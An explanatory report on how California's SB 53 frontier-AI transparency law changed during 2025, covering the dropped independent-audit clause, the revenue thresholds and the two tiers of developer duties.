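# What safety advocates conceded in the 2025 negotiations over California's SB 53

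## What was SB 53, and how did its text change during 2025?

Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires companies training the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state, and refrain from punishing certain employees who raise safety concerns. State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, wrote the bill, and three advocacy groups formally co-sponsored it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a much stricter bill by Wiener on the same subject. The text he signed was also much milder than the version a legislative committee had approved that July.

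CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an entry in the nonprofit newsroom's database of California legislation, reproduces the signed law and earlier versions. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model using more than a set amount of computing. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report any critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and send Cal OES regular summaries of the risks they find in using their models internally. The Attorney General can sue them for up to $1 million per violation.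 The law also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation, and a consortium will plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute if the legislature funds it.

The law's computing threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The law counts every step that went into a model, including later fine-tuning, so the figure measures total work, not speed. Wiener's office said companies at this level spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

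A frontier AI framework is a company's own account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company would consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside evaluators, and its protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft. The state does not judge the quality of what the company writes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a September 11 hearing, calls this a "very light-touch approach". The framework is enforceable because another clause requires a large frontier developer to follow it, so a developer that breaks its published commitments violates the law.

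Each transparency report covers a single model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies may put all this in the system card, the technical document that many of them already publish with a new model.

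SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. Harms such as bias, fraud against individuals or job losses fall outside the definition unless they reach that scale by one of those routes.

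### The 2024 veto and the Working Group report

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system. For a first offense, fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for a repeat offense, 30 percent.

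In his message vetoing SB 1047, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, when smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that it did not rest on empirical evidence about where the technology was going.

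He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, according to *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), a newsletter from MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation. Safety advocates therefore had little reason to expect much help from the working group. Yet MultiState found the group's principles surprisingly close to those of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

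The final report came out on June 17, 2025. SB 53's co-sponsors summed up the report's approach as "trust but verify." Under this approach, the state lets developers decide how to make their models safe, then requires them to show outsiders what they did. The Working Group recommended published risk assessments, stronger whistleblower protections, and an incident reporting system that is mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It based its case partly on the history of the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. AI laboratories likewise know more than anyone else about their models' risks, so policy made without that knowledge is poorly informed. The group also favored third-party assessment and legal thresholds that the state could revise as the technology changed.

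The report endorsed no particular bill, as the co-sponsors acknowledged in a letter of support, but it gave Wiener a text by the governor's own experts that he could turn into statute nearly point by point. MultiState noticed SB 53's resemblance to SB 1047, but SB 53 took over only the disclosure requirements of the earlier bill. It never contained the ban on releasing dangerous models or the duty to keep a shutdown switch.

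### Who was at the table

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside organization that helps develop the bill and campaigns for it. SB 53 had three sponsors: Encode, which began as a youth movement on AI policy; Secure AI Project, which works on legislation about severe AI risks; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. A broad coalition backed them, including the state labor federation, the University of California, and safety organizations such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute.

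Only legislators can vote on a bill or amend it, so when people say that the advocates conceded something, they mean that Wiener and his colleagues changed the text and the co-sponsors kept supporting it. The co-sponsors did keep supporting it, since the Assembly committee's analyses from July and September both list all three as sponsors.

That committee, Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was the only policy committee in either house to hold hearings on the bill's transparency rules, and it held two. The Senate's policy committees had heard the bill in the spring, before it contained any such rules, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee heard it on July 1, one week before the rules were added. Bauer-Kahan also presented the bill on the Assembly floor.

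Trade associations opposed the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association took the position "oppose unless amended", meaning that changes to the bill could end their opposition. The Chamber of Progress argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague, that companies would spend their time documenting far-fetched scenarios, and that published reports could expose trade secrets or reveal weaknesses to attackers.

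Anthropic supported SB 53. It is the only frontier developer on CalMatters' list of organizations that took a position, though such lists reflect formal letters, not private lobbying. The governor's office isn't on any such list, but it did not need to be, because everyone in the negotiation knew after 2024 that Newsom was prepared to veto a Wiener bill on frontier AI.

### How California amends a bill

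A bill can change at several points on its way through the two houses, and SB 53 changed at nearly all of them. The simplest way is an author's amendment, in which the author gives the committee new wording before a hearing, the house prints it, and the same committee hears the new version. Wiener amended the bill this way on February 27 and July 8, and those two amendments lengthened it more than any others.

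A committee can also approve a bill on the condition that it is changed, which the record lists as "do pass as amended." The new text usually appears in print a day or more after the vote. Bills that cost money must then go through an appropriations committee, which sets the expensive ones aside in a "suspense file" and decides on them together. The committee often trims the bills it passes. The Assembly's appropriations committee put SB 53 on its suspense file on August 20 and released it with amendments on August 29. Its staff expected the state's Department of Justice to need about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, and the Government Operations Agency estimated $2.5 million for planning CalCompute.

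The last chance to rewrite a bill comes on the floor, when the full house considers it. A heavily amended bill can go back to a policy committee for another hearing, a step called re-referral. If the second house has changed a bill, the house where it began has to accept the changes in a concurrence vote, where members can only approve or reject them as a whole.

Senators passed one version of SB 53 in May and received a very different one in September. The Senate's floor analysis treated the entire transparency act as an Assembly amendment, because it was added after the Senate first passed the bill.

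### The texts and the votes

*Legislative Research*, from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, lists the ten official texts of SB 53 that the legislature published: the bill as introduced, seven amended versions, the enrolled version that went to the governor, and the final statute. The dates and votes below come from the legislative history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

| Date (2025) | Step | What the text contained | Vote |
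|---|---|---|---|
| January 7 | Introduction in the Senate | A statement of intent to legislate on frontier models | None |
| February 27 | Author's amendments | Whistleblower protection and the CalCompute consortium | None |
| March 25 to May 23 | Three Senate committees | The same bill, with small amendments on March 27 and May 23 | 13-0, 13-0, 6-0 |
| May 28 | Senate floor | Whistleblower protection and CalCompute | 37-0 |
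| July 1 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | Whistleblower protection and CalCompute | 12-0 |
| July 8 | Author's amendments: the July 8 text | New duties to publish safety protocols and transparency reports and to report incidents | None |
| July 16 | Assembly Privacy Committee: the July committee text (in print July 17) | Adds audits, a $100 million revenue line and penalty amounts | 10-0 |
| August 29 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | Approval on condition of amendments | 11-1 |
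| September 2 | Appropriations amendments in print | No audits; revenue line at $500 million | None |
| September 5 | Floor amendments: the September text | The remaining cuts; reports go to Cal OES instead of the Attorney General | None |
| September 11 | Second hearing in the Privacy Committee | September text | 12-1 |
| September 12 | Assembly floor | September text | 59-7 |
| September 13 | Senate concurrence | September text | 29-8 |
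| September 29 | Governor's signature | September text, as Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025 | None |

Sources disagree on one vote count and two dates. LegiScan gives the July 16 vote as 10-0 in its list of roll calls and 9-0 in its history of actions; the committee later used 10-0. The concurrence roll call appears under both September 12 and September 13, but the history of actions lists the Senate's decision on September 13. MultiState dates the introduction to February, when the bill first had any substance, but the bill was formally introduced on January 7.

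Nobody in either house voted against the bill until August 29. But California legislators often decline to vote when legislators elsewhere would vote no, so this is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks. Five of the fifteen members of the Privacy Committee did not vote on July 16.

### Growth until July, cuts in September

The January bill was a placeholder. It declared that the legislature intended to establish safeguards for frontier models, possibly drawing on the findings of the Working Group, which had not yet reported. For the next five months the bill was about whistleblowers and CalCompute. MultiState reported that some safety advocates were disappointed by its modesty, since it lacked the reporting and auditing rules they had fought for in SB 1047.

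The Working Group published its final report in June. Around the start of July, the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a federal budget bill a moratorium that would have largely blocked states from enforcing AI-specific rules. With the moratorium gone and the governor's experts publicly supporting transparency, Wiener expanded SB 53 on July 8. He called the new language "a working draft" and promised that it would keep changing in response to feedback, so the July wording may not be the advocates' settled position.

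The July 8 text already contained the core of the eventual law: a published safety and security protocol (the later "framework"), transparency reports, and incident reports. It included a civil penalty but no amount. Eight days later the Privacy Committee made the bill tougher. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for the July 16 hearing, presented most of the amendments as further recommendations from the Working Group. Developers would have to state the capability thresholds they used and disclose when a model crossed one. They would also have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the bill would not require that ability, as SB 1047 would have. They would have to report an imminent threat within 24 hours and undergo yearly outside audits from 2030, and the bill now stated penalty amounts. The casualty threshold for a catastrophic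 risk also fell from 100 people to 50 between the July 8 text and the version in print on July 17.

One committee amendment, however, narrowed the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, to spare smaller startups. Even the most demanding version of the bill therefore already included a concession on who had to comply.

Two sets of amendments narrowed the bill. The appropriations amendments, in print on September 2, struck the audits and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The floor amendments of September 5 made most of the remaining cuts, such as lowering the maximum penalty and narrowing the definitions of an incident. Several July additions remained, including the 24-hour rule and the 50-person threshold, and the September text added some duties, such as a yearly review of the framework. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed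 thirteen ways in which the bill had been narrowed since July, all "to address opposition concerns". The committee did not name the opponents, match them with the changes, or say what part the governor's office had played.

The Assembly suspended three of its procedural rules between September 5 and September 12 to get the bill through. Committee staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, and the Senate floor analysis of the final bill does reprint two outdated letters. In one, the co-sponsors praise the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered, which the September text had removed. In the other, the Chamber of Progress attacks a $100 million computing-cost threshold that had left the bill in July. The letters are good evidence of the two sides' views on earlier drafts, but not of their views on the compromise.

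This report uses "concession" only for a provision that appeared in a published 2025 text of SB 53 and that a later text removed or weakened. The shutdown requirement and release ban of SB 1047 do not qualify because Wiener dropped them before the 2025 negotiation began, and no version of SB 53 contained them. Audits, which were also in SB 1047, do qualify because they were in the July committee text and were removed in September.

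By that measure, most of the provisions the advocates conceded had been in the bill only briefly. The audit clause was in print for 47 days, the penalty amounts for 50, and the original versions of the publication and incident-reporting duties for 59. Neither house held a floor vote on any of them, because the Senate voted before they were added and the Assembly voted after they were removed or changed. In these cases, the advocates gave up wording that one policy committee had approved, in a draft whose author had said it would change.

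From February 27, the bill's whistleblower chapter covered contractors who worked on a developer's risk management. That coverage was still in the bill when the Senate passed it 37-0, but it was removed from the September text.

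## Why were independent audits added in July and dropped in September?

The audit requirement entered SB 53 through the Assembly Privacy Committee. The July 8 text required developers to report on their use of outside assessors but not to hire any. A developer had to describe in its safety and security protocol how much it would use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to what degree outsiders could reproduce its results. If it hired an assessor, its transparency report had to give the results, the time and access the assessor got before release, whether the assessor was independent, and any limits the developer had placed on the assessor's work or on discussing it.

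Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw SB 53's lack of independent audits as a gap. In their analysis for the July 16 hearing, they compared it with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a New York bill that has since become law in amended form, and called RAISE's third-party audits arguably the most significant difference between the two. Wiener agreed to add audits along with the committee's other amendments. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) gave the audits as its example of what the committee had added.

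It isn't clear who first proposed the clause, but it seems more likely to have come from the committee than from the co-sponsors. Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, wrote two other bills that dealt with AI auditing, AB 1018 and AB 1405. The co-sponsors' letter of support, reprinted in the July analysis, discusses four recommendations of the Working Group report that SB 53 carried out, and a duty to hire outside assessors is not one of them. That omission is weak evidence of what they wanted, though, because they wrote the letter to defend the July 8 text, which did not require audits.

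### What the clause required

The July version would have required every "large developer" (a company above the bill's computing and revenue thresholds) to hire an independent third-party auditor at least once a year from January 1, 2030. The auditor would have determined whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety and security protocol over the prior year, where it had failed to comply, and whether any of the protocol's passages were too unclear to judge compliance.

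The question about unclear passages matters because SB 53 leaves the content of the protocol to the company, so a company could pass any compliance check by writing a vague one. A promise to apply "appropriate safeguards", for example, is very hard to break. The July clause would have required an auditor to list such passages as findings.

The developer would have had to give the auditor all the materials it had produced to comply with the act, plus anything else reasonably necessary. The auditor could therefore have read the trade secrets and security details that the bill let developers redact from what they published. Developers that made redactions had to keep the unredacted versions for five years, but the bill gave no other outsider a routine right to read them.

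The auditor's team needed at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and at least one with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models (large general-purpose models, the category SB 53 then covered). The developer had to keep the full report for five years. The auditor had to send the Attorney General a high-level summary that fairly presented the outcome within 30 days of finishing. The auditor could not knowingly misstate or omit a material fact. An auditor who broke the rules faced a civil penalty of up to $10,000.

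The public would have seen the findings only in an annual report, where the Attorney General combined them and removed the names. The Attorney General could share the summaries with the governor, the legislature, and state or federal agencies, but the bill exempted them from the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom-of-information law. The clause did not give the Attorney General a right to the full audit report or require developers to fix what auditors found.

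### The argument for audits

The committee based its case mainly on the Working Group report, which it quoted at length. The Working Group argued that transparency is only as good as the information developers have, and that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of such a new and fast-moving technology, so outsiders have to assess them too.

According to the Working Group, outside evaluators have advantages that in-house teams and paid contractors cannot match. Thousands of people are willing to test these models, far more than any company employs. They come from more varied backgrounds than the developers' staff, so they notice different problems. They also have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

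The report also argued that if companies must publish their safety measures and someone verifies them, a company that cuts corners will stand out and its competitors will have a reason to do better. Verified compliance might also reduce a developer's exposure to lawsuits.

The report's historical example was the energy industry, whose internal simulations had predicted serious and possibly irreversible harm. The Working Group thought stronger third-party assessment could have given policymakers independently validated evidence in time to limit the damage. The committee's staff went further and suggested that early independent audits could have changed the course of the climate crisis, which seems overstated.

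Staff added their own arguments. They wrote that a teacher wouldn't let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty, and that the state shouldn't wait for a disaster before asking for independent checks. They also defended the clause as industrial policy, since a legal duty to hire AI auditors would create demand for a useful service that the market doesn't produce by itself. The 2030 start date gave the auditing industry what they called a four-year runway.

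The Working Group's reasoning applies only partly to the July clause. Its first argument concerns large numbers of people testing models without a contract with the developer. The clause called for one firm, which the developer would choose and pay, to compare the developer's conduct with a document, and it did not require that firm to test a model. The report calls evaluators whom a developer hires "second-party contractors", and the bill did not define "independent" in a way that would have kept its auditors out of that category. The argument about competition depends on the public being able to see the verified results, which the July committee text kept confidential. The clause did follow the report's more general principle that someone other than the developer should check.

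### The argument against

Critics said that the auditors did not exist yet. Several respondents to the Working Group's March 2025 draft report described third-party evaluation as immature, citing a lack of agreed standards, a weak science of measuring what models can do, and evaluators' difficulty in getting access to the systems. Staff acknowledged that people had raised the same concern about AB 1018, AB 1405, and Senator Padilla's SB 420.

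Testimony on AB 1405, a bill to create a registry of AI auditors, gives a fuller version of the dispute. Citizen Portal, a website that covers public meetings, reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature". She said AI auditing had no objective standards and no professional framework for judging auditors, so a registry would lead to uneven audits and breed distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, a group that later backed SB 53, replied that business could not function without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI systems.

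The analogy is weak in one respect, because financial auditors work from shared accounting rules and there is no comparable rulebook for deciding whether an AI model is safe. SB 53's clause largely avoided this problem by having auditors check each company against its own protocol. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of measurement to find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, on schedule, and took the promised steps if a model crossed a threshold. The shortage of auditors also looks less serious because Wiener described the companies that train such models as "a limited number of labs", and each would have needed one audit a year.

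The concern about quality is harder to answer. A developer could have shopped around for a lenient auditor, since the clause set no professional standards beyond the two kinds of expertise, and the maximum penalty of $10,000 would have done little to deter a firm that wanted to keep a large client. The four-year lead time gave the market a chance to solve this problem, but the bill made nobody responsible for solving it. A registry like the one in AB 1405 might have been a start, though Bennett objected that a registry without standards would do more harm than good.

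### How the clause came out

The audit clause stayed in the bill until the end of August. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), dated August 26, still lists independent third-party audits as a section of the bill. The appropriations amendments then removed the clause from the text printed on September 2.

The floor analysis of that text, which the California Legislature (2025) published for members about to vote, repeats the July list of additions almost word for word, including the capability thresholds, the shutdown disclosure and the 24-hour rule, but omits the sixth item, the audits. Staff carelessly left in a description of the civil penalty as unspecified, which came from the July 8 text. They evidently copied most of the old summary, changed the revenue figure and removed the audits, which suggests they knew the clause had been dropped.

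The California Legislature's (2025) floor analysis of the September 5 text lists the removal of the audit requirement first among the "recent amendments." The list also includes the rise in the revenue threshold, which was already in print on September 2, so it covers two rounds of changes and doesn't conflict with the earlier date for the removal.

Cost to the state does not explain this cut very well, although an appropriations committee is supposed to look at cost. Developers would have paid for the audits. The Department of Justice's cost estimate covered work such as reviewing incident reports, publishing reports, investigating and enforcing, and the committee's summary of it does not mention audits. The Attorney General would have had to read some summaries from 2030 on, presumably a handful a year.

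Nobody involved in the negotiations explained why the audits were dropped at the September 11 hearing, which CalMatters (2025) transcribed. Wiener described the main changes to the bill without mentioning audits. Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, said the last round of amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders and brought the bill closer to the Working Group's recommendations. But in their analysis for the same hearing, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the deleted audit clause had matched the Working Group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Billen may have been thinking only of the September 5 amendments, which were made after the audits had been removed. The staff attributed the removal, like the rest of the narrowing, to "opposition concerns", but none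 of the opposition letters they reprinted in July or September mentions SB 53's audit clause.

### What the law still requires on outside evaluators

The signed law still has two provisions on third parties. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks and check its safeguards, and must summarize their involvement in each transparency report, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. Neither provision requires a developer to use an outside evaluator, so a company that used none can comply by reporting that.

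Both provisions come from the July 8 text, which was stricter, so they were not a substitute that the advocates won in exchange for audits. The September text dropped the details about an assessor's access, its independence and the limits on what it could disclose. In a transparency report, a two-day outside evaluation under a contract that banned criticism could now look much like a thorough one.

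The surviving language is close to what the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies requested in their July letter. They wanted developers to be able to rely on existing documents such as model cards and to provide only a high-level summary of their evaluations and of "the involvement of third-party assessments, if any", and the signed law allows both.

### How much did the advocates lose?

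Removing the audit requirement changes nothing until 2030, because no audit would have happened before then. The legislature would also have had four years to weaken or repeal the requirement, and the same trade associations would probably have asked it to.

The audit would have been fairly weak. It would have checked whether a company followed a document that the company had written and could change, if it published the new version with a justification within 30 days. For a company that knowingly skipped its audit without putting anyone in danger, the July scale capped the penalty at $100,000, quite possibly less than the audit would have cost.

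SB 1047's audits would have assessed whether developers complied with the bill itself, which would have imposed real safety duties. SB 53's July audit clause was milder, and advocates gave it up in September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, an explainer on the signed law, lists annual audits among the SB 1047 provisions that SB 53 passed without but leaves out the July clause, so a reader could easily conclude that advocates gave up on audits after the 2024 veto.

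Even so, removing the audits left a gap in enforcement, because no one outside a large frontier developer now has the regular task of checking whether it follows its own framework. The Attorney General will have to rely on employees who come forward, incident reports, and contradictions in what companies publish. The outside testers whom developers hire are among the people best placed to notice a broken promise, but as the committee's September analysis points out, the bill's whistleblower rules don't protect them.

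The loss of the auditor's check for unclear passages may be the more serious one. In July, the Chamber of Commerce coalition had objected to the requirement that protocols describe procedures "in specific detail", arguing that a developer should not be tied to a particular technique once a better one appeared. That is a reasonable point about technology that changes quickly, and the September text accordingly requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each topic. This made vague frameworks easier to write just after the legislature had removed the auditor, the only person whose job was to object to them. A company's duty to comply is only as strong as its written commitments, and the law now relies on the company's customers, critics and competitors to press for precise ones.

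Dropping the clause also meant that advocates now need a new law to require audits, whereas companies would have needed one to avoid them if the 2030 date had stayed in the statute. Advocates would have to get another bill through both houses and signed by a governor. Because the audits were still four years away, putting that burden on companies was probably most of the clause's value. The clause had obvious flaws, including that it didn't define independence and kept the results confidential, but a later legislature could have fixed them before the first audit.

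### Audits in other state bills

SB 53's July clause would have created demand for AI auditors but specified little about who could be an auditor. AB 1405's registry was meant to give clients and the public some way to identify auditors. Audits would probably need both measures to work, and as long as one is missing, the Chamber of Commerce's argument that standards must come first can be used against the other.

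The New York example is less solid than the committee made it sound. Staff argued in July that the passage of RAISE, together with the Working Group report, showed how important audits might become. However, their footnote links to an amended print of the New York bill, marked "A", and bills often change again before they pass. When staff updated the comparison for the September hearing, they kept most of it but dropped the paragraph on audits, even though SB 53 had just lost its own audit clause, which should have made the contrast sharper. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the two bills while RAISE awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. It lists higher penalties and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk among the differences, but not audits. The most likely explanation is that New York's legislators removed the audits before they passed the bill, in which case California's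 committee cited a precedent that no longer existed.

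## Which companies and models did the bill end up covering?

The audit clause would have applied only to "large developers", a term from the July texts. Between July 8 and September 5, legislators changed who counted as a large developer, or which rules applied to them, three times. The July 8 text covered anyone who had trained, or begun training, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and that threshold stayed the same through to the signed law.

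The bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the level at which the European Union's AI Act treats a model as posing systemic risk by default. SB 1047 used the same compute threshold, along with a test of whether a model had cost more than $100 million to train. Trade groups criticized FLOP as a measure of danger, but none of them asked for a different number in the letters that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in July.

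The July 8 text also already included the rule that later training counts toward the total. Suppose a company uses 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model and another 0.3 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty). The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which puts the company over the 10^26 threshold. Without this rule, a developer could have argued that each stage was too small to count.

### The revenue test

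The July 8 text had no revenue test. For the July 16 hearing, Wiener agreed to amend the definition of a large developer to also require more than $100 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Committee staff noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure when describing its own proposal for transparency rules. The $100 million threshold in SB 1047 was for the cost of training a model, which a company could meet with almost no revenue.

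The increase to $500 million predates the September 5 floor amendments, since it appears in the version of the bill that LegiScan dates to September 2. Nobody has published a reason for choosing that figure.

Committee staff attributed the higher revenue threshold, like the other changes that narrowed the bill, to opposition concerns, but no one asked for it in the opposition letters they reprinted. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to any test based on a developer's size. Someone may have asked for the increase privately, and companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million had the most obvious reason to.

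One change to the revenue test, however, broadened the bill's coverage. The July committee text counted the revenue of "the person" who trained the model, while the September text also counts the revenue of the developer's affiliates, as Mayer Brown notes. An AI laboratory that earns $50 million but belongs to a corporation earning $5 billion could have claimed to be outside the July version, but it counts as a large developer under the signed law.

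The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company's status lags behind its growth. A laboratory that earned $50 million in one year and $2 billion in the next would keep the lighter duties until the second year ended. The advantage is that each company knows on January 1 which rules apply to it.

### Two tiers of duties

As of September 2, the bill still seems to have placed no duties on a company that trained a 10^26 FLOP model but earned less than $500 million. That would mean this version covered the fewest companies. Floor amendments three days later restored a lower tier of duties for such companies.

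Under the September text, anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold is a frontier developer and has some basic duties. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of the law's obligations apply only to large frontier developers.

| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report for each new frontier model | Seven basic facts | The same facts, plus summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under its framework |
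| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| No materially false statements | About catastrophic risk | About catastrophic risk and about its compliance with its own framework |
| No retaliation against employees the law protects | Yes | Yes, and it must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Published frontier AI framework that the company must follow | No | Yes, with a review at least once a year |
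| Summaries for Cal OES of risks from internal use | No | Yes, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |

The seven facts are the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None concerns safety, except perhaps the restrictions, and most companies would put all seven on a product page without any law. The valuable duties in the lower tier are incident reporting and employee protection, but even these are weakened because the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

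People on both sides have described the bill as if it had no lower tier. In September the Chamber of Commerce coalition wrote that the bill applied to models above the computing line only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. Anthropic praised the bill for exempting smaller companies. The official subject line probably added to the confusion, since the enacted statute, California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), still has the words "large developers" after the title.

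The new structure also got little public discussion. At the September 11 hearing, Bauer-Kahan allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

### Three example companies

Suppose three companies without affiliates have each trained one model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. They earned $50 million, $300 million and $5 billion in the previous year.

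| Revenue | July 8 text | July committee text | September 2 text | September text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | All duties | None | None | Basic duties |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties | None | Basic duties |
| $5 billion | All duties | All duties | All duties | All duties |

"All duties" means all the duties in that version of the bill, and the duties themselves also became lighter by September.

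The advocates lost the most on companies with around $300 million in annual revenue. Under the July committee text, such a company would have had to publish and follow a safety and security protocol, publish its risk assessment results, hire an auditor every year from 2030, and pay penalties for violations. Under the signed law, it has to publish the seven facts, report incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

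The July committee text would have left out the $50 million company entirely, including from the whistleblower chapter, which used the same definition of a large developer. The September text requires the company to report dangerous incidents. Compared with the July 8 text, the advocates gave up most of what they had asked of this company, but they gained something compared with the committee's version, which is usually taken as the bill's high point.

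The bill would have covered a $5 billion company under any of the thresholds negotiated, so for companies of that size the negotiations affected only what the duties contained.

It is unclear how many companies training models at this scale have annual revenue between $100 million and $500 million. Wiener's office put the cost of such training in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company in that range would spend about as much on one model as it earned in a year, or more. A laboratory with rich investors could do this, but there can't be many of them.

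### Smaller models from covered companies

The September text also narrowed the range of models covered, a change that received less attention than the revenue threshold. In the July texts, the computing threshold decided which companies the bill covered, and a company that had trained one model above it had duties for all its foundation models, whatever their size.

A developer could exclude some models from its safety protocol but had to explain how it did so. The July 8 text let it exclude models that did not pose material catastrophic risks. The committee narrowed this to models incapable of posing such risks and required the developer to identify the models its protocol covered.

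In the September text, the duties apply to frontier models, defined as models whose own training took more than 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a company with a very large general-purpose model also trains a smaller one, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, on broad data that includes a lot of virology. The July text would have required the company to cover the smaller model in its protocol or explain publicly why that model could not cause a catastrophe. Under the signed law, the company can release the smaller model without a transparency report, and it is encouraged but not required to report incidents involving that model.

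In a July letter, the Chamber of Commerce coalition complained that the bill treated "frontier" and "foundation" models as nearly the same thing and made developers justify leaving models out. The September text resolved that complaint. But the coalition had also warned in the letter that smaller models could be more dangerous than larger ones, as Newsom had when he vetoed SB 1047. If they were right, the July approach was better, since it at least made the biggest companies account for their smaller models.

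The practical loss depends on what companies do voluntarily. A large frontier developer can still apply its framework to everything it builds, and a company worried about biological weapons has good reasons to do so. But the bill no longer requires developers to tell the public when they decide not to.

### The argument over size

The opponents' best support on thresholds came from the governor's own experts, the Working Group. In their September letter, reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association quoted the Working Group report as finding that thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics "seem to be generally undesirable". The Working Group reasoned that small organizations can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek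 had shown, and that a test based on company size might also cover huge firms from other industries that are only exploring AI.

The Working Group was not enthusiastic about computing thresholds either. It thought that if legislators used them at all, they might work best as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve closer attention, though it conceded that computing might still be the most attractive cost-based measure. In July, committee staff quoted this passage to justify adding the revenue test. That was an odd use of the report, because the Working Group had warned against revenue tests too.

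The worry about firms from other industries mostly doesn't apply to SB 53, because revenue matters only for a company that has already passed the computing test. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales has no duties under the law unless it trains a frontier model.

DeepSeek, the trade groups' example, is a harder case, but it is mainly an argument for a lower computing threshold or a test based on what models can do. A company that can build a dangerous model with less than 10^26 FLOP is outside the law whatever its revenue, so lowering the revenue threshold would not bring it in.

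The trade groups said they wanted a test based on risk. Risk is the right thing to measure in principle, but it is hard to write into a statute. A company can plan how much computing it will use before training starts, but it can learn what a model is capable of only by testing it afterward. The Working Group noted that thresholds differ in when they can be determined, how measurable they are and how well outsiders can verify them, and computing does better than capability on at least the first two. In the reprinted letters, the closest the trade groups came to a concrete alternative was to suggest that the bill anticipate national or international benchmarks for evaluating models.

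Sparing small firms was a weak reason for the revenue test, because the test only helps companies that have already trained, or begun training, one of the largest models in the world. It was still the usual defense. Committee staff wanted to avoid undue burdens on startups, and Anthropic argued that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and shouldn't carry unnecessary regulation. The co-sponsors had written in July that the computing threshold alone "would impose no burden on smaller companies". If so, there were no smaller companies left for the revenue test to protect.

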